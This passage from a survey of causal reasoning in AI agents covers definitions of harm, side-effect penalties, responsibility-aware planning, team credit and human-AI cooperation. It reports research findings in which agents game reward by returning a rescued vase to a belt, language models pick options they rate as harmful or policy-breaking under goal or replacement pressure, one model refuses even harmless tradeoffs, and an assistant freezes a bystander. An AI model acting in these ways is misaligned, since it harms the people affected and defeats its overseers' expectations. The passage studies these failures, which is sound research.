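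The word "random" matters here because trial results alone don't determine the expected harm. A clinical trial of either treatment would find that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. Those figures are compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. At the upper end, everyone who died after treatment would have lived without it. The honking car's records left the same kind of gap, and filling it in either case takes a model of the mechanism as well as the figures. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the agent has such a model, and otherwise suggest calculating an upper bound on the harm.

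Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 in shares and expects a return of about $100, though it could easily be $100 more or less. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

- An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000.
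- An assistant that also penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however much weight it gives to variance. With enough weight, it cancels the investment.
- An assistant that penalises harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, either makes the trade or enlarges the investment, depending on $\lambda$. It never lowers her expected return.

The second assistant goes wrong because it treats losses that the market would have caused anyway as if they were its own doing.

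Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to the drug aripiprazole, using a statistical model fitted to trial data. The dose with the best average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, while a strongly harm-averse agent ($\lambda = 100$) chose 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. These figures were calculated rather than measured in patients, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have fared without the drug, which no trial can observe.

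### Why outcome data are not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no way of training an agent without counterfactuals will make it avoid harm in every situation, though some work in particular cases. In the example, giving deaths after treatment B a larger penalty than deaths after treatment A leads the agent to choose A.

An action counts as strictly harmful if another action would have given the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem covers every objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, so its average can be calculated from records. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful policy maximise it, even if the agent retrains fully in the new conditions. The harm-penalised objective never has this flaw, provided $\lambda$ is above zero.

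Suppose the manufacturers change both drugs so that A now kills a random 20% of patients and B hurts nobody, while both survival rates stay at 80%. The agent still penalises deaths after B more heavily, so it still chooses A. Retraining doesn't help because the new records look exactly like the old ones.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- A single agent takes a single action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.
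- The agent has at least two options besides the default.
- Outcomes matter to the person as well as actions. For any two of these options, the best outcome of one must be better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would break this condition.
- Only the link from actions to outcomes changes.

It shows that a harmful change exists, but not that one is likely. If an agent already maximises the patient's own utility, the definition of strict harm also applies only when actions tie exactly, as A and B do, because without a tie the agent would already be choosing the only best action.

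A more serious limitation is that the harm-averse agent is safe only if its causal model is correct, including after the change. In the swap, an agent that still believed A was harmless would choose A too, however large its $\lambda$. The theorem therefore covers what an agent should aim at, but not how it would learn the correct causal model. Nayebi's result adds to this problem, because an agent trained only to get good outcomes has no particular reason to learn the counterfactuals it needs to avoid harm.

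### A rival definition of harm

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to measuring harm against a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition. Beckers et al. think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident.

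They also object to relying on the but-for test. In one of their examples, a military drone meant to bomb a rebel camp bombs a nearby refugee camp by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, because the rebels were about to kill them all. Simply comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the bombing therefore shows no harm, just as the but-for test clears both soldiers in the firing squad.

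Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the standard. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of that outcome, rather than of a better one. "Actual cause" has Halpern's meaning, so one may hold other facts fixed when imagining the alternative.

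The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

The default utility separates harming people from failing to help them. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, whose income depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip. The causal model is the same in both places, but the default differs. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people who disagree about harm see that they disagree about the default.

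The list of alternative actions can matter just as much. In the main example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, less than the 10 seconds its design allows for the driver, Bob, to take over. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob has a minor injury instead of a severe one. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that steering into the fence was justified. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the stationary car. If the car could have alerted him and he is right that he could have swerved in time, it strictly harmed him.

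The definition gives a strange result for the two treatments. Suppose the default is that everyone survives, and the model records what each patient died of. Treatment B then harms all twenty people it kills, including the ten who were dying anyway, because the drug killed them before the disease could. That seems reasonable. But the definition allows comparison with any alternative, and B would have saved sixteen of the twenty patients who die under A. The definition therefore implies that A harmed those sixteen, although A never hurt anyone.

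Richens and colleagues object more generally that the rival definition classifies harmless actions as harmful. One solution is to set each patient's default to the outcome they would have had without treatment, since Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with the context. With these defaults, A harms nobody, B harms ten, and the two definitions agree. They also agree on the drone case once Richens and colleagues use a more elaborate version of their definition, which counts only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. Beckers and colleagues reply that whoever picks the paths can then choose them to get the verdict they want.

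The simpler definition is easier to compute. Under the rival definition, deciding whether an action caused harm is at least as hard as deciding whether it was an actual cause, which is intractable for large models. Beckers and colleagues expect the models in real disputes to be small enough to check every possibility. That may be true in court, but checking every possibility is impossible in the aripiprazole model, where the dose and the symptoms vary continuously.

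### Penalties for side effects

Both definitions require the agent to know what is good or bad for the person affected. Another approach tries to manage without this knowledge by discouraging the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied it in agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the agent receives

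$$\text{reward for the task} - \beta \times d(\text{current state},\ \text{baseline state})$$

where $d$ measures how far the current state departs from the baseline and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent crossing a room should then walk round a vase, because breaking it saves only a moment. But it can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

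The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but this causes problems when other people are also changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so some agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

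If the baseline is instead how the world would be now had the agent never acted, the agent leaves the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. This inaction baseline causes a different problem in a second simulation, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

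Krakovna and colleagues solve both problems by comparing the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also simulates what would follow from both states and compares the outcomes.

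The measure of distance from the baseline matters too. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred, because both are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalize the agent for how much harder each possible state has become to reach, averaged over all states. This penalty led the agent to push a box somewhere it could still be moved from, instead of into a corner.

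The best combinations passed all three of these tests, but under favorable conditions. The simulations were tiny, the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and the researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each simulation. The exact measure requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible in environments much larger than these.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent already in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent does nothing. A method that compares the agent's actions with that crash doesn't penalise it for spilling coffee over the seats. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but then someone has to define the right baseline for each task, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

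### Planning to avoid responsibility

An agent can also ask of each plan whether it might later be responsible for a bad result. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define a planner that does this for several agents who act at once and cannot communicate. It takes in:

- a description of what each agent's actions do;
- the starting situations that the agent considers possible;
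- an outcome to avoid, written in a logic that can express statements about time, such as "the cars collide at some point".

The planner doesn't know what the other agents intend, so it treats everything they could do as possible. It then looks for cases in which the agent would be responsible for an outcome. An agent is actively responsible if its actions guaranteed the outcome, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. The agent "anticipates" either kind of responsibility if it would bear it under at least one possible behaviour of the others.

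If two cars reach a junction and both drive on, they collide. Each is passively responsible because it could have prevented the collision by waiting, but neither is actively responsible because the other could also have prevented it. If both wait forever, each is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

Looking ahead avoids the problem that the firing squad posed for judging responsibility in hindsight. In an example from Parker and colleagues, three men push a car off a cliff, though any two of them would have been enough. In hindsight, none is passively responsible, because none could have prevented the fall by holding back alone. But before they act, each man has to allow for the possibility that only one of the others will push, which would make his own push decisive. A planner that avoids passive responsibility therefore rules out pushing for each man. If all three follow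 the plan, the car stays where it is, although none of them could have guaranteed this alone.

Parker and colleagues prove more generally that if every agent follows a plan under which it cannot be passively responsible for missing a shared goal, the group will achieve that goal if it is possible. But such a plan may not exist. At the junction, a car trying to cross safely can choose any moment to go, and the other car might choose the same one. If it never goes, it might turn out that it could have crossed safely, so no plan rules out passive responsibility. The planner also doesn't use probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million collision the same as a likely one.

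*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) introduces a weaker requirement that an agent can always meet. The agent follows a strategy, which can react to events, instead of a fixed plan. Suppose a robot must make sure a plant gets water exactly once, and it waters the plant in the morning. If it then rains in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the excess, since it could have chosen not to water the plant. But it has an excuse, because not watering would have failed in dry weather.

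Passive responsibility is inexcusable only if the robot had another strategy that would have done at least as well whatever the weather, and better in some weather. If the plant needs water at least once, for instance, never watering it is inexcusable. There is always a strategy that no other beats in this way, so the planner can rule out inexcusable responsibility and still have a strategy to follow. This rule would let a car cross at the junction.

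These checks can require a lot of computation. For fixed plans, checking whether an agent might be passively responsible is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For strategies, the worst-case time to check for inexcusable responsibility is doubly exponential in the length of the descriptions of the outcome and the environment. The doubly exponential function $2^{2^n}$, for example, equals 256 when $n$ is 3 and about 18 billion billion when $n$ is 6. Most of this computation comes from planning itself, because finding a strategy that is sure to achieve a goal already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

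Both planners consider only the outcomes that someone has listed, so a robot that plans perfectly to avoid responsibility for a dead plant may still flood the room if nobody listed flooding.

### Whether language-model agents act on what they foresee

Language-model agents seldom run explicit calculations like these. When one does something harmful, it may have failed to predict the harm, or it may have predicted the harm and gone ahead anyway. Better causal knowledge would help only in the first case.

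The causal reasoning tests described earlier give some evidence that models fail to predict consequences. In ACED, even the strongest models almost never found a working repair when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. An agent that can't work out such effects could easily harm the second group without expecting to. But those tests scored repairs and explanations, and the models never had to choose between a goal and somebody's safety.

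*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests that choice by having a language model manage a farm, hospital or other business and pick one of two options. One option achieves the operational goal but harms people, for example by causing more minor injuries among farm workers. The other harms nobody but performs worse. The options state the harm, so a harmful choice can't be explained by a failure to predict it. In a second set of scenarios, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so the sensible choice is to pursue the goal.

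| Model | Avoided harming people | Pursued the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

When Simhi and colleagues asked the models how harmful the options were, the models' answers agreed with people's. They conclude that the harmful choices came from wrong priorities, not from misperceiving the harm. Some models also chose the harmful option much more often when a sentence in the prompt stressed the importance of the goal.

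Claude Sonnet 4 almost always avoided harming people, but the second column shows that it avoided damaging furniture nearly as often. Its good results may therefore come from avoiding anything described as damage, without weighing the consequences. Still, all the models chose the harmful option less often when it affected more people, so what they knew about consequences had some effect on their choices, though often not enough.

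The scenarios were deliberately hard. The harm was described as rare and difficult to trace, the AI was threatened with consequences such as replacement, and competitors were said to be doing the same thing already. The AI also had to choose between two options, and refusals were scored as mistakes, whereas a real manager might look for a third option. The models date from 2025 and all have successors, so their individual scores matter less than the finding that a model can rate a harm as people do and still choose the option that causes it.

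Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for an explanation inside three open models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2. The models worked in a simulated office with tools for handling code, data and access rights. The researchers presented each situation in two ways, asking the model either to judge whether to allow or block an action or to choose its next action from a list. Sometimes a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. An "unsafe" action here is simply one that broke a stated policy, such as a rule about who may receive a file, so this too tests whether models act on their judgments, not whether they foresee consequences.

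When the models chose an action, their internal activity still carried information about which actions were safe. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal activity during judging and applied it unchanged during choosing. Given one safe and one unsafe action, the probe would rank them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This counts against one possible explanation, that the model loses track of the problem by the time it acts.

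The researchers then altered the models' internal activity directly. A push in the direction that made a model judge "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on which action it preferred as an equally large push in a direction chosen to change the action. In another test, a model wrote its verdict and then chose an action in the same text. When the researchers held the written verdict at "block", a strong push in the judgment direction changed the later choice no more reliably than a random push did.

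In Mistral, though, the written verdict itself affected the later choice. When the researchers replaced the internal activity behind the judgment and let the verdict change with it, the choice shifted strongly if the verdict flipped between "allow" and "block", and hardly at all if it stayed the same. Asking an agent for a verdict before it acts may therefore help somewhat, even if the internal activity that produces the verdict has little direct influence on the action. These experiments measured which of a few fixed actions the models rated as more likely, and the models did not carry any of them out.

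## Working with people and other agents toward a shared goal

Agents that share a goal can still work badly together, because a shared reward leaves each agent unsure what it contributed. Suppose every robot on Pearl's football team gets a point when the team scores. If a defender gives the ball away and a teammate wins it back and scores, the defender still gets a point. A defender that learns only from points will then give the ball away more often.

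### Credit within a team

One approach is to reward each agent for the difference it made, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken some default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that these "difference rewards" usually require a simulator that can replay each moment once per agent, and that someone has to choose the default action. Researchers trying to define harm also disagreed about how to choose a default.

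Their own method, COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent), needs neither. During training, a neural network called a critic sees the whole situation and learns from experience to estimate $Q$, the total reward the team can expect from any combination of actions. An agent's action $x$ then scores

$$\text{score}(x) = Q(s, x, o) - \sum_{y} p(y)\, Q(s, y, o)$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $o$ is what the other agents did. The sum runs over every action $y$ the agent could have taken, and $p(y)$ is the probability that it would choose $y$, given what it has seen. This sum is the counterfactual baseline, the expected reward if the others acted as they did and the agent chose its action again.

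For example, a robot is helping its team unload a lorry. Given what its teammates are doing, the team's expected reward is 10 if the robot lifts and 4 if it idles. If the robot is equally likely to do either, the baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Subtracting the baseline gives lifting a score of +3 and idling a score of −3, so training makes the robot more likely to lift.

Now suppose a teammate drops a crate, which costs the team 6 whatever the robot does. Lifting now brings the team 4, no more than idling did before, so the team's reward alone gives the robot little reason to prefer lifting. But the baseline also falls by 6, to 1, so lifting still scores +3. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting the baseline does not bias what the agent learns, because the baseline does not depend on the agent's action.

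Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft. Each unit was a separate agent that could see only about as far as it could shoot. They compared COMA with an otherwise identical method whose baseline was the average for the whole team, so an agent still got credit when a teammate did well. They also tried a simple hand-written rule of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time.

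| Team | Hand-written rule | Team-average baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 35% | 83% | 87% |
| Five marines | 66% | 71% | 81% |
| Five wraiths | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Two dragoons and three zealots | 63% | 39% | 47% |

The figures are average win rates. Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 percentage points, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap for three of the four teams. On the mixed team, the hand-written rule beat both learned methods. All the teammates were AI agents. The counterfactual reasoning took place only in training, since the trained units fought without the critic, and the experiment doesn't show whether they could have worked out which unit's mistake lost a battle.

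COMA's "counterfactual" baseline belongs on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, intervention, because the critic estimates the average result of each action and ignores what actually happened. COMA's score is therefore closer to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, which also compares expected results, than to a judgment about who caused a particular defeat.

Recent methods for teams of language models come closer to the top rung. StarCraft's random events prevented Foerster and colleagues from replaying a battle with one move changed. Such replays are often possible with language models, because the written log can contain everything the next agent will see. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) makes this point and concludes that researchers can run the alternative that COMA only estimates, along with its consequences.

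A rerun may still turn out differently by chance, which also made reruns unreliable for tracing a team's failures. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random draws in the actual and alternative runs, so that they differ only in the changed choice. Pearl's three steps hold background conditions fixed in the same way. The method requires that any tools the agents use, such as a search engine, give the same answer to the same request, or that someone has stored the earlier answers.

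Other methods change what gets the credit, or try to make the calculation cheaper:

- A method called C3 gives credit to single messages by estimating how the run would have gone if a message had been different or missing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the cost grows with the length of the run and the number of messages.
- *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses cheaper baselines, often calculated from runs the training has already produced, to discourage agents from coasting on their teammates' work. It also explains why an older alternative to COMA suits language models badly. QMIX builds the team's value out of a separate value for each agent, and assumes that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. A message that helps one reader and misleads another breaks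 that assumption.
- *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) replays an agent's policy with and without a request for information, in situations that look the same to the agent but differ in facts it cannot see. It takes the cost of asking into account. It distinguishes this kind of credit from rewards for causal influence, which depend on how far an agent's action changes what another agent does.

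### Modelling a partner

These methods need many practice runs with the same team. A person working with an AI agent for the first time won't play thousands of games with it, so the agent needs some idea in advance of how people behave. A causal model of the partner can help in three ways.

Causal understanding can help an agent work out what its partner wants, because people's goals cause their actions and the agent can reason backwards from action to goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The human player disliked onions and collected only tomatoes. An AI partner that had trained with a varied group of other AI agents added onions anyway, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

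For example, suppose the agent initially thinks the person is equally likely to want tomato soup or onion soup. Suppose also that people who want tomato soup take a tomato 90% of the time, and people who want onion soup take one 20% of the time. After the person takes one tomato, the probability that they want tomato soup is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After they take a second, it is 95%.

A causal model can also predict how the partner will respond to the agent's actions. A log of past encounters may be misleading, as it was for the honking car. If a robot signals to people in a corridor mostly when it is crowded, its signals will coincide with failures to get through, even if the signals help. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) studies this kind of problem by calculating the effect of a robot's signal from the same data with and without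 a causal adjustment.

Finally, the agent can work out where its help would make a difference. If the person is one step from the tomatoes and twelve from the plates, fetching a tomato saves them one step and fetching a plate saves them twelve. Wu and colleagues made this comparison when they removed the helper from the game and let the other player carry on alone.

### Cooking with people

Most experiments on teamwork between people and AI agents have used the cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the version that researchers use in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, and both earn 20 points. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks easily get in each other's way.

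At the time, the most successful game-playing programs had learned by playing against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because an opponent's mistake can only help the program, whereas in a shared task a partner's mistake hurts both. In their example, an agent chooses an option that could earn the pair 8 because it expects its partner to make the best move. The partner makes the other move, and they earn 1, the worst possible result.

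Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained with an imitation of human players to agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five game kitchens. They built the imitation from some of these games and used the rest to build a second imitation for testing. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human scored significantly higher on average than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

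The self-trained agents had fixed habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually tried to go around in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

This experiment varied the partner model and the human data behind it together, and did not vary causal understanding separately. The imitation only predicted what people tend to do in each situation and could not adapt to its partner as real people did. In simulation, a planning program did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly inaccurate.

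Carroll and colleagues also considered a rival explanation, that the imitation human was erratic and so prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent on many kitchens. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues have since found that an agent can work well with people after practising only with itself, but in many different kitchens. This makes the rival explanation look stronger than it did in 2019.

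Zhang and colleagues' agent, CECP, trains in many kitchens and with many partners. It also learns to predict how the kitchen will look a moment after it acts. To do this well, it has to anticipate what its partner will do. The researchers asked 73 people to play with CECP and five other kinds of agent, in random order, in two kitchens where CECP had not trained. Four of the other five had trained in those kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all five, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

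Of the agents in this section, CECP comes closest to learning how its own actions and its partner's together change the world. But in the tests with people, its nearest rival lacked both the varied partners and the prediction task, so that comparison doesn't isolate the prediction task's effect. Removing the prediction task alone lowered scores, but Zhang and colleagues tested this only in games between AI agents.

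Other studies with people changed other parts of the agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) varied the training partners, and its agents coordinated well with 40 people in 60-second games. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) identifies its teammate's type of strategy and adjusts as they play. It outperformed earlier agents when paired with people, but it differed from them in both training method and partner model.

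*DPMT* (2025) tested the effect of modeling a partner more directly. Its agent uses a language model to reason about what its partner is thinking. When the researchers removed only that component, scores with human partners were lower on all three maps. However, the human partners were told to follow a fixed strategy, so they couldn't adapt as people normally do. Reasoning about a partner's thoughts also isn't the same as knowing how the partner would respond to a different action, although the two overlap.

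A capable agent should also identify when the person can do something better. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) had four AI models work through a maze with people and varied how much of an advantage the person had. Models that were better at solving the maze alone were also more selective about involving the person. With only four models and few participants, this is only an association, and the models presumably differed in many ways besides their causal understanding.

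### Robots among people

In *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) gave an explicit causal model to a wheeled robot that had to cross a mock poster session and a mock buffet. In the model, the time and place influence how crowded it is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot, and its speed affects how fast the battery drains.

The robot learned the structure of this model in simulation, from an hour of data for each event. Castri and colleagues then kept that structure and re-estimated only the probabilities, using two minutes of observation per event with 20 volunteers. When it plans a route, the robot adds up the distance, ten times the expected crowding and five times the expected battery use, and takes the route with the lowest total.

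A standard shortest-route planner led the robot into the crowds, and the robot abandoned the task after reaching 3 of 9 points along its route at the poster session and 2 of 6 at the buffet. With the causal planner, the robot took longer routes, 37 and 31 metres instead of 21 and 19, and reached every point. These points lie along a few routes and are not separate trials, and Castri and colleagues leave a larger evaluation to future work.

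The comparison also provides little evidence about causal understanding, because only the causal planner had a forecast of the crowds. In its model, nothing influences the time of day, so setting the time and observing it lead to the same forecast. A simple table of how crowded each place is at each hour would probably have led to much the same detours.

One of their simulation tests does isolate the difference between observing and intervening. The task was to predict how much battery the robot would use at full speed. Obstacles both slow the robot and drain its battery, so records of full speed come disproportionately from clear corridors and can make full speed appear to use less battery than it does. One prediction used those records directly, while the other averaged over obstacle conditions according to how often each occurs overall, just as the calculation for the honking car averaged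 over drunk and sober pedestrians.

Castri and colleagues ran 50 tasks at each of five obstacle rates, from 10% to 50%, and the causal prediction had the smaller error at every rate. But the test evaluated battery predictions and involved no human partner.

People's reactions are much harder to predict than a battery's behavior. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) uses a causal model to predict how people will judge a robot that leads them somewhere, and to correct the robot's path when the predicted judgment is poor. To test the corrections, the researchers had to show the robot's new path alongside the person's original path, because nobody knew how that person would have followed a robot that moved differently. They suspect the mismatch between the two paths made the robot look too fast or badly coordinated.

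No experiment appears to have had people work with two versions of an agent that differed only in causal understanding. Such an experiment would need to give both versions the same training data and planner, and both would have to predict people equally well under familiar conditions. The experimenter would then change the conditions, for instance by moving the plates so that people had a new reason to walk left. If Pearl is right, the version with the causal model should adapt sooner and its team should serve more soup.

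### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant that misjudges a person's goal may work hard at the wrong task. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that it could avoid guessing and instead increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings, which researchers call empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complex environments. They measure how much a person's current action $a^H$ reveals about a future state $s^+$, given the current state $s$:

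$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

For example, a person in a hallway is equally likely to push the left door or the right one. If both are locked, the person stays in the hallway whichever door they push, so the measure is 0. If an assistant unlocks both doors and they lead to different rooms, the person's action determines where they end up, and the measure is 1 bit. If each door sometimes jams, the measure is between 0 and 1 bit. The assistant tries to maximise the total over time, with later moments counting for less.

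Myers and colleagues call their measure *effective* empowerment because it depends on what the person tends to do, not on everything they could do. A decisive person may therefore look powerless. For example, someone who always chooses the left door scores 0 even when both doors are open, because their action is fully predictable.

They also prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a person's average reward, which measures how well they get what they want, is at least proportional to the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that people mostly choose well, that every state is reachable, and that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The last assumption matters most, because real people care intensely about a few outcomes and not at all about most others. An assistant could therefore give someone many more options without providing the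 one they need.

They tested the assistant in Overcooked with a simulated human that imitated real players. The table shows average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Guessing the person's goal | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

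In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. The comparison changed both the assistant's objective and the method of learning it, so the gains can't be attributed to better causal knowledge. The alternatives tested were also weak, since acting at random did about as well as guessing the goal in two kitchens and much better in the third.

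No real people took part in that study. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant, because such assistants often start well and then write functions that the programmer didn't want. Programmers preferred the new assistant to a baseline. This study, too, tested a different objective.

People don't always want more influence. Myers and colleagues point out that an assistant should not discourage a family from having a child, even though a child would leave them with fewer choices of holiday. An assistant can also give people what they want but take away their influence. In an Alignment Forum post about agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If an assistant kept the lawn watered whatever he did, the grass would be green, but his choice about the sprinkler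 would no longer affect it. They leave open when a digital assistant strengthens or undermines a person's agency.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates this on a 5-by-5 grid obstructed by boxes and walls. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals, and the assistant helps only the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if they have less influence over where they end up than they would with a randomly acting assistant.

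Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer and pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
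| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Assistants that could freeze people froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that freezing removed the noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. Each row uses the same layouts and abilities, so the gap between 27% and 96% comes from the assistants' objectives.

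In other layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

One remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained influence in 52% of the layouts, with no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people's interests equally, but know of no objective way to choose the weights.

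## Cooperating when interests conflict

In Yang and colleagues' simulations, a single assistant settled the conflict between the user and the bystander by choosing whom to help. In a social dilemma, nobody is in charge, and each party's interest conflicts with the group's. An agent that better understands the consequences of its actions may therefore have either more or less reason to cooperate.

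### Two games

In one version of a public goods game, four players each have 10 points and decide, once and in secret, whether to put them into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, so each point a player contributes returns half a point to that player.

| Other players who give | You give 10 | You keep 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 | 25 |
| Two | 15 | 20 |
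| One | 10 | 15 |
| None | 5 | 10 |

In every row, you finish with 5 fewer points if you give than if you don't. But if all four players give, each finishes with 20 points, twice as many as if nobody gives.

Causal knowledge can make an agent less cooperative here. Suppose a program learns from a log of past games in which groups of friends always gave everything and groups of strangers gave nothing. Each friend finished with 20 points and each stranger with 10. A program that looks only for correlations would conclude that giving raises its score, so it would give. A program with a causal model would infer that friendship explains the difference and that giving lowers its own score by 5 points. If its only goal is to maximize its own points, it will keep them. The log can mislead a program in the same way as the records of the honking car, but in this case the mistake benefits the other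 players.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round. But suppose each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects forever.

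Defecting now gains you 2 points at once and costs you 2 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if you can expect at least one more round on average:

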